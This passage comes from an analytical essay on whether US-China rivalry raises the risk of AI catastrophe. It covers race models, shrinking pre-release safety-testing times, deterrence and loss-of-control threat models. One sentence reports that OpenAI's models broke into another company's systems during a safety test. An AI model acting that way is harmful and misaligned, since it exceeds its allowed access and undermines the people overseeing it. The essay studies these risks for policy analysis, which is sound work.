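Talk of a race with China can also affect the risk, whether or not China is racing. Leading the Future, a political action committee that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman supports, argues that rules on AI would "stifle innovation" and help China gain superiority. By mid-2026 it had raised more than $125 million in a year, according to the Financial Times report that Ferguson cites. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order to set up a voluntary review of new AI models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not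 want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June.

It is hard to know how much of this would change if the rivalry ended. Some officials sincerely fear China and might accept stricter rules if they no longer did. A company that opposes rules because they cost money would probably find another argument. Leading the Future already has one in the claim that rules "stifle innovation," which doesn't depend on China.

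### Are both states racing towards superintelligence?

Some analysts think that Washington largely created the race. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues this in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. Researchers first proposed restricting computing hardware to prevent anyone from misusing AI. Around 2021 and 2022, Triolo writes, policymakers in Washington shifted their focus to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips. The policy was based on a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all others.

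Triolo finds little sign that China began with the same idea. He describes the developers of its most advanced models as civilian companies that work on civilian uses of AI and have little or no connection to the armed forces. China also presented a new network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, similarly argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence.

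But even on Triolo's account, the race may since have become real. He calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and expects that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding. China answered the American controls by banning exports of critical minerals, and the technology company Huawei has been trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls.

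Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Ferguson reports that China trails the United States in chips and in the performance of its best models, but leads in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres. He also cites an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for special protection of "national strategic assets" and more work on the risks of frontier technologies. This is good evidence that China is competing for technology and security, but weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, since a government that only wanted a strong economy and a modern army would also build data centres and protect its technology.

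Some Chinese companies are more explicit than their government about pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The same difference exists in the United States. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force, but neither phrase mentions superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim at systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. The race towards superintelligence is easier to document between companies than between governments.

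Even a clear official warning from Beijing about loss of control would be better evidence that it might negotiate than that it had stopped competing. Chinese leaders who believed that advanced AI could escape human control would have a strong reason not to race, but the heads of American AI companies have warned of catastrophe for years while building ever more powerful systems. China would also gain from limits that held back the leading country, and Ferguson thinks it needs arms control now for that reason.

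The dispute affects which scenarios are achievable. If the race is mainly an American perception, the United States could end much of it by changing its own policy. If China is racing too, American restraint would achieve less. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### Would the companies keep racing?

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of American companies, which he compares to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. He claims that if the superpowers competed less, the companies would have less need for "mafia-like behavior", but he doesn't explain how this would happen. He proposes an arms control agreement between the governments and a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.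 The companies would not need their own agreement if easing the rivalry between the governments were enough to restrain them.

Other parts of Ferguson's account suggest that much of the corporate race would continue without the rivalry. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations early access to Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson interprets this as a threat to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI, which was not included, quickly proposed an alternative. He also cites an estimate that the industry may invest up to $9 trillion in five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion of profit a year, and therefore about $2.7 trillion of revenue. Investors would want that return even if the United States and China were not rivals.

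Barnett and Scher rate four kinds of danger in several possible futures, and their ratings also suggest that corporate competition matters a great deal. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both in a future like the present, where companies race with little regulation, and in one where the US government runs a single national project and races against other countries. Only an international halt gets a low rating. So in their judgement, replacing the race between companies with a race between states does not make the risk of losing control acceptable. We can't tell from the ratings how much each race contributes, because "high" could mean 30% in one future and 60% in the other, and because states would still be rivals in the future where companies lead.

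Part of the corporate race may still depend on the rivalry, because the rivalry gives governments a reason not to restrain AI companies. Trump cited the US lead over China as a reason for postponing even a voluntary review. If better relations led the US government to regulate AI companies strictly, the race between them would slow, and P0 might be well below the 18% in the table. But if the government left them alone for the sake of economic growth, nearly all of the corporate race would continue, and the risk would remain close to today's.

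## By what steps could rivalry raise or lower the risk?

Rivalry can affect the risk of AI catastrophe only by changing what companies, officials and armed forces do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps several kinds of catastrophe as chains of steps. One chain leads from a hazard (an AI model that can help people make biological weapons) to an event (the release of such a weapon) and then to mass deaths. Rivalry would come before the hazard, as one of the conditions that make the later steps more or less likely.

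At least seven paths could connect the rivalry to an AI catastrophe.

| Mediator | What rivalry might do to it | What might follow | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work in companies | Companies hurry | Staff miss a dangerous flaw | Raises it |
| Domestic rules | Governments avoid rules that could slow their own companies | Companies release systems that a regulator would have stopped | Raises it |
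| International limits | The two governments fail to agree | AI becomes more powerful before anyone knows how to control it | Raises it |
| Military use and war | Armed forces adopt AI hastily, and crises become more dangerous | AI contributes to a disastrous attack, or a wartime government drops its safeguards | Raises it |
| Security | Companies guard their models against foreign spies | Fewer reckless people obtain a dangerous system | Lowers it |
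| Deterrence | Each government threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects | Both countries slow down | Lowers it |
| Balance of power | Neither government gets far ahead | Neither can use AI to rule without opposition | Lowers it, on a wide definition of catastrophe |

A full diagram would also have arrows from corporate competition to safety work and to domestic rules, because companies hurry to beat each other and lobby against rules that cost them money. The pace of AI progress would have arrows to both the rivalry and the risk, so it can confound an estimate of how much the rivalry contributes to the risk.

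Some effects also feed back into the rivalry. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in the Harvard International Review, describes a vicious cycle in which an arms race prevents agreements, the lack of agreements increases suspicion, and suspicion accelerates the race. The causal diagrams that epidemiologists use can't contain loops, but an analyst can represent the cycle by giving each step a date. For example, rivalry in 2026 makes talks fail in 2027, which worsens the rivalry in 2028.

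Each path needs evidence that rivalry changes the mediator and that the mediator changes the risk. If rivalry halved the time companies spend on safety tests, but longer tests would not have prevented any catastrophe, this path would add nothing to the risk. Most of the evidence concerns whether rivalry changes the mediator.

### Three dangers of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a US-China race to superintelligence would carry three dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and humanity might lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, while the third is new and, according to the paper, could be far worse.

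Only the third is always an AI catastrophe in the sense used here. If China won and its leaders kept control of their AI, many people might consider that a disaster, but AI would not have taken control from humanity. A war would count only if AI helped cause deaths on a huge scale or took control as a result.

Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons why racing could lead to a loss of control. It is faster and easier to build powerful AI without making it safe. A race would leave less time for research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and would draw money and staff away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, so outsiders would know less about the dangers. Even if most developers were careful, they would disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everybody.

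*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, warns that officials in an AI race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought falling behind was worse. It compares this reasoning to that of people in the Cold War who said they would rather be dead than live under communism.

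These are arguments about what people would probably do under pressure, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of any of the effects.

### Less time and effort for safety

Companies sometimes let outside organisations test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what developers and testers have published about how long these tests lasted. The table shows some of its entries. METR and SecureBio are independent testing organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

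| Model | Release | Time for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
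| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

For comparison, a European Union code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

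The figures are rough because an AI model gathered them from public documents and a person checked only some of them. The entries also measure different things, and many companies publish no times. But testers describe the same change. TechBriefly (2025), a technology news site, reported that eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, including some employees, said they now had "just days". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers said in July 2026 that they had days where they used to have weeks.

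The reason testing time fell is harder to establish. By September 2024, METR had less than a week with o1-preview. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its most surprising models a few months later, so they can't have caused this drop, although a more general fear of China might have contributed. OpenAI already had strong American competitors by then, and Axios describes the testers' problem as arising while American companies race each other.

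There are other explanations too. Companies now release models more often, and some of these models differ less from their predecessors than GPT-4 did. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on companies to give them access voluntarily and have to "stay on their good side", which makes it hard to demand more time. A better study would compare testing times shortly after a competitor's release with those in quieter months, and treat Chinese and American competitors separately, but the published record contains too few models for that.

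Other evidence shows more directly that companies react to each other. OpenAI has reported that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) cites this episode to support the possibility that when a company warns the public about a danger in its own model, competitors also learn how advanced the model is and may speed up. The paper adds that public records can't show whether one such warning from Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule.

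*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the second model adds little danger once the first is available. A Chinese release could presumably trigger these provisions as well as an American one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments.

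*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in a race. The experiment paired volunteers, who repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But choosing Unsafe also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

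The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks did not predict Unsafe choices either. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

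This fits the idea that developers copy each other's haste, but the researchers found the pattern after their predictions failed, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment. Because every volunteer was in a race, the experiment can't show how much safer people would be without one, which is the comparison P0 requires. The players also didn't represent companies or states in particular, so the result doesn't help separate the two.

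Competition can also improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that customers value reliable systems and courts can make companies pay for harm, so the effect of competition has to be established in each setting. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggests that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public backlash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that companies he competes with for staff copy Anthropic's safety practices once recruits say they are joining Anthropic because of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety practices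 are inadequate.

The study of 272 experts also shows why expert opinion can't easily separate the effect of pressure on companies from that of pressure on governments. Its definition of an AI race covers "developers or state-like actors", so an expert who rated the race as dangerous might have been thinking of OpenAI and Google or of the US and China. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the pressures separately. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while a government may avoid safety measures if it thinks other countries won't adopt them.

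The best evidence for the second link is TechBriefly's report that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some worrying abilities only after two. Testers with one week would presumably have missed them. But Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important moment, because a clever AI with the wrong goals would do harm during training or internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. Longer testing before release would not prevent this kind of harm and might give it more time to happen. More secure tests and more alignment work during training could help more.

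### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone could copy to run the model themselves. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

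The delay shows that a leading company can slow some of its work while both kinds of competition continue. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it also had new investors to satisfy. But the effect on the pace of AI was probably tiny. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, as did its competitors' work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

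Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to do more, postponing AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks if the practice continued throughout the period of fastest progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

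A delay of two or three days could still lower the risk noticeably if the staff used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, but it could also make almost no difference. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training anyway.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6–12 months. An American company that paused alone for four months would therefore mainly have to worry about other American companies, while if all of them paused for two years, the main worry would be China. Corporate competition probably explains more of the haste over individual releases, and great-power rivalry probably explains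 more of the difficulty of slowing the whole industry for a long time.

Amodei had blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom two months earlier, in an essay that called for slower progress. Karpf (2026) criticized the essay and doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace, but agreed with him on that point. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* blames the danger on technology companies chasing market share and investors' money.

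### Have past races made technology less safe?

The best documented cases of rivalry weakening safety come from aviation and space travel. In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737 airliner quickly because Airbus, its European rival, was winning orders with a more efficient aircraft. Two of the updated planes, called the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule in ways that endangered passengers. The rivalry in this case was mainly between companies rather than states.

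In the race to the Moon, the pressure to hurry came from a rival state. In January 1967 three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. The official review board found many faults in the spacecraft's design, manufacture and quality control. The board didn't work out how much haste had contributed, but Gene Kranz, one of NASA's flight directors, told his staff that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day. Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz spacecraft failed. Every earlier attempt to test a Soyuz without a crew had gone seriously wrong.

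NASA did not fly a crew for about 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and it still reached the Moon first. If NASA had taken some of that time before the fire, the astronauts might have lived, and the United States would apparently still have won the race.

These cases make it plausible that haste reduces safety, but they can't show how often it does, because people remember them for the accidents. Suppose historians studied ten technologies that developed in a race and ten that did not, and found that two in each group had a serious accident. Racing would have had no measurable effect, but someone who looked only for accidents in races would still have two persuasive stories. Doll and Hill avoided this mistake by comparing lung cancer patients with people who did not have the disease.

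A fair sample would include races that ended well and accidents that happened without a race. In 2020 several companies raced to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, and American and European regulators still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Russia approved its own vaccine, named Sputnik V after the first satellite, before completing a trial of that size. No disaster followed, so few people would call this a dangerous race, even though the government skipped an important check. For AI, the vaccine example suggests that a race does less harm when a regulator can insist on full testing.

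### Weaker rules at home

American officials and executives have often cited China when arguing against rules for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt both warned Congress that regulation could slow American companies and help China, according to the Harvard International Review essay. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. After Amodei's first essay in September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

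The stated reason in all these cases is pressure from China, but it may not be the only reason, or even the main one. Rendall and his co-authors point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which would save money if there were fewer rules. They compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups with something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If fear of China decided American policy, one would expect the government to restrict those sales before it gave up safety rules at home.

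A government that sincerely fears China doesn't have to keep its AI rules weak. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues in his second essay that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as chip controls, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Two governments facing the same rival could therefore make opposite decisions about regulation.

The second link depends on what the rules would contain. The International AI Safety Report says companies left to themselves may do too little about safety, because many of the harms would fall on other people and might be impossible to trace to the company responsible. There is also little evidence so far that companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. A law that required serious testing and let a regulator block a dangerous model would probably lower the risk, although the Harvard International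 Review essay said in 2023 that it was unclear whether regulation could meaningfully help to solve alignment. A law about labelling AI-generated pictures would make almost no difference to the risk of catastrophe, so if rivalry blocked such a law, that would not be evidence that rivalry had raised the risk.

### Failure to agree on limits

This path depends more on the two governments than the other paths do, because companies cannot sign treaties. Suspicion makes it harder for the governments to share research or let inspectors in, and each may fear that the other will cheat.

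How much the failure matters depends on how much extra time researchers need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

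Either estimate is longer than the American lead of 6–12 months. If Lifland is right, the United States could get the time it needs only through an agreement that included China, and rivalry might be preventing the most useful measure. On Amodei's estimate, the United States might not need an agreement if it could lengthen its lead by slowing China down. But even if the two governments were on good terms, they might choose not to limit AI because they wanted the economic growth, in which case rivalry would not be what prevented an agreement.

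Rivals can sometimes cooperate on safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each side was safer if the other kept control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the same logic applies to AI, since no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and they recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment. The two countries also joined treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons and on biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which helps explain why so many people insist on verification.

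### Hasty military use and war

Rendall and his co-authors describe several ways in which an AI race could make war more likely. Armed forces could automate more of their decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch its weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent by building a partly automatic system for retaliation, known as the "dead hand".

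AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. Governments can't count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, and cyberattacks may already have damaged a country's defences without its government knowing. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win. If one country's AI were improving very fast, the other might also attack before it fell too far behind. Taiwan adds to the danger because a dispute over the island could coincide with a dispute over the chips made there.

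The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and attacking the other country's data centres would be extremely risky because both countries have nuclear weapons. The pressure on this path comes from the rival government, though arms companies may encourage it.

War could raise or lower the risk of AI catastrophe. A government at war might give AI control of more weapons and abandon safety tests it would require in peacetime. But a war over Taiwan could destroy the island's chip factories, slowing AI development for years. Such a war might kill millions of people and still lower the risk of AI catastrophe, which is one reason a government shouldn't judge its policies by that risk alone.

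### Better security

Fear of foreign spies gives companies a reason to protect their models. Anthropic said that securing its weights was one of the main purposes of its six-week delay. Good security also keeps out terrorists and reckless developers, and it prevents theft from erasing a lead that a careful company could use for safety work.

Part of this benefit only repairs damage that the rivalry causes. If the two governments were on good terms, China would have less reason to steal American models, and companies would need less protection. To find out whether rivalry lowers the risk on this path, researchers would have to compare companies' security against today's spies with the weaker security they would have against fewer spies. No one has published measurements that allow this comparison. Security can also become the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues warn about if a company refuses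 to let outside researchers examine its models.

### Mutual deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which governments deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI. If one country began a reckless attempt to build superintelligence, others could sabotage it, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each government might hold back. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

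If deterrence worked, rivalry would slow both sides down. It might even lead the US government to restrain American companies it would otherwise be unwilling to regulate, because it would not want a private project to provoke a Chinese attack. Without the rivalry, this restraint would disappear, and the corporate race might continue at full speed.

It isn't clear that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop such a programme, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looked harmless. Governments would probably risk bombing them only if they saw a rival's AI improving very rapidly, and by then it might be too late. The threat of sabotage could also lead developers to hide their work from both inspectors and spies.

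So far there is no good evidence that fear of sabotage by the other country has slowed an American or Chinese project. Neither Amodei's account of the six-week delay nor the commentary on it mentions such a threat. Whether deterrence lowers the risk also depends on the alternative. It might be safer than American companies racing unopposed, but it would probably be more dangerous than a verified agreement, which could slow both sides without threats of attack.

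### A check on unlimited power

Some people want the United States to win the race because they fear that China would use superintelligence to build a permanent dictatorship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would also help with safety, because the leader could use part of that lead to work on alignment. Rendall and his co-authors reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator too, and that nobody can be sure the leader would use its lead for safety. Two powers of similar strength could each limit what the other did with AI.

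A permanent dictatorship run by people with the help of AI would not be an AI catastrophe as defined here, since people would still be in control, but many who study existential risk would count it as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An analyst who includes it should say so and use the wider definition for both P1 and P0. Otherwise, the benefit of a balance of power will count in only one of the two estimates.

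Ending the rivalry by agreement could create a similar danger. The AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One objection to such plans is that a binding deal might guarantee the Chinese government its share of power forever, including control over anyone who later lived in the parts of space it settled. Today an autocracy can collapse, lose a war, or change course after its leader dies. An agreement enforced by AI systems might remove some of those possibilities. The danger would be smaller if the agreement only limited AI for a fixed period and left open who would govern afterwards.

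## When does the effect of rivalry depend on other conditions?

Rivalry between the United States and China may be very dangerous in some circumstances and almost harmless in others. Epidemiologists call it effect modification when the size or direction of a cause's effect depends on another condition. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reports data in which asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer by about 0.6 percentage points among nonsmokers and about 3.6 points among smokers.

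Corporate competition might also modify the effect of rivalry. A government that drops its safety rules out of fear of China may do little harm if no company is in a hurry, but more if several companies are already racing, because those rules may have been the main thing slowing them down. The table gives invented risks of AI catastrophe for the four combinations of rivalry and corporate competition.

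| | No corporate competition | Corporate competition |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 2% | 6% |
| Rivalry | 4% | 20% |

Rivalry adds 2 points to the risk when companies don't compete (4 − 2) and 14 points when they do (20 − 6).

If the two causes acted independently of each other, we could add their separate effects. Rivalry alone adds 2 points to the baseline of 2%, and corporate competition alone adds 4, so the risk with both would be 8%. It is 20%, which leaves an excess of 12 points:

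20 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 12

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this quantity the interaction contrast on the additive scale. Researchers who know only relative risks can calculate a similar figure, the relative excess risk due to interaction. Compared with the baseline, the relative risk is 2 for rivalry alone, 3 for corporate competition alone and 10 for both:

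10 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 6

The excess is therefore six times the 2% baseline risk, or 12 percentage points again. Removing either cause would eliminate all 12 points, so the shares of risk due to rivalry and to corporate competition can add up to more than 100%.

### Adding or multiplying

We could also predict the combined risk by multiplying. Rivalry alone doubles the risk and corporate competition alone triples it, so together they would multiply it by six, from 2% to 12%. The actual 20% is higher than both predictions, but with other values the combined risk could be higher than one prediction and lower than the other.

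| Risk with both causes | Compared with adding (8%) | Compared with multiplying (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | no interaction | lower than predicted |
| 12% | 4 points higher | no interaction |
| 20% | 12 points higher | 8 points higher |

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two causes both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Saying only that rivalry and corporate competition "interact" therefore adds little to saying that both affect the risk.

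The additive scale is more useful for deciding what to change. Removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cases of lung cancer, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. But asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6 among non-smokers and by less than 5 among smokers, so an official who looked only at relative risks would wrongly start with the non-smokers' homes.

An analyst could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose the risk were 12% with both rivalry and corporate competition. Ending the rivalry would lower the risk from 12% to 6% if companies were competing, but only from 4% to 2% if they weren't. Because rivalry doubles the risk in both cases, the analyst might wrongly conclude that corporate competition makes no difference to the value of diplomacy.

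### If safety is very cheap or very costly

Rivalry can't add much to the risk if AI would be safe or disastrous regardless. If the risk is 95% without rivalry, for example, rivalry can add at most 5 percentage points. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of how the effect can rise and fall between these extremes.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

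A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 0.1, the most capable team leads the others by at most a tenth of a point in capability, so the race depends mainly on which team takes the fewest precautions. If µ is 10, differences in capability are usually much larger than the one point lost to complete safety.

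The three authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
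- If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table applies this formula to two teams whose enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, as it might if relations between their governments got worse.

| µ | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 | Increase |
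|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 1.5 | 0% | 25% | 25 points |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | none |

More enmity adds little risk when safety requires a large sacrifice, because even teams on fairly good terms then take almost no precautions. It adds none when safety requires little sacrifice, because even bitter enemies then take every precaution. Depending on the sacrifice, the same increase in enmity can add anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points to the risk of disaster. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that complete safety is possible and that a team without precautions always causes a disaster.

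The risk also depends on the number of teams. At µ = 1 and enmity 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Rivalry could reduce the number of teams if a government that feared China merged its AI companies into a single national project.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', more teams can make the race safer. At enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if µ is 5. In this version of the model, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and with five teams it is less likely that all are weak.

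Every team in the model feels the same enmity towards every other. In reality, an American company might accept losing to another American company but not to a Chinese one. Better relations between the governments would then reduce only some of the enmity.

### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is often no safer when every team knows how far the others have got. Their formulas give the following risks for two teams.

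| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the leader takes risks if its rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. Publishing the capabilities raises the risk in the upper row and lowers it in the lower row.

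The team with the higher score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their players are two states with the same choices and payoffs as Armstrong's teams, but a state that is ahead wins only with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 52% if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

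More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is then more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is safer with both states' capabilities public if m is below about 6. If m is higher, the race is safer when each state knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close drop their precautions, which is more dangerous when a tiny lead settles the outcome.

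Accurate information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what it reveals. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented this buildup. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public and genuine, and it made the United States speed up its own satellite programme, which succeeded four months later.

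These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they are weaker evidence for the model, because the authors chose them as illustrations and the number of missiles a country builds doesn't measure how many precautions it skips.

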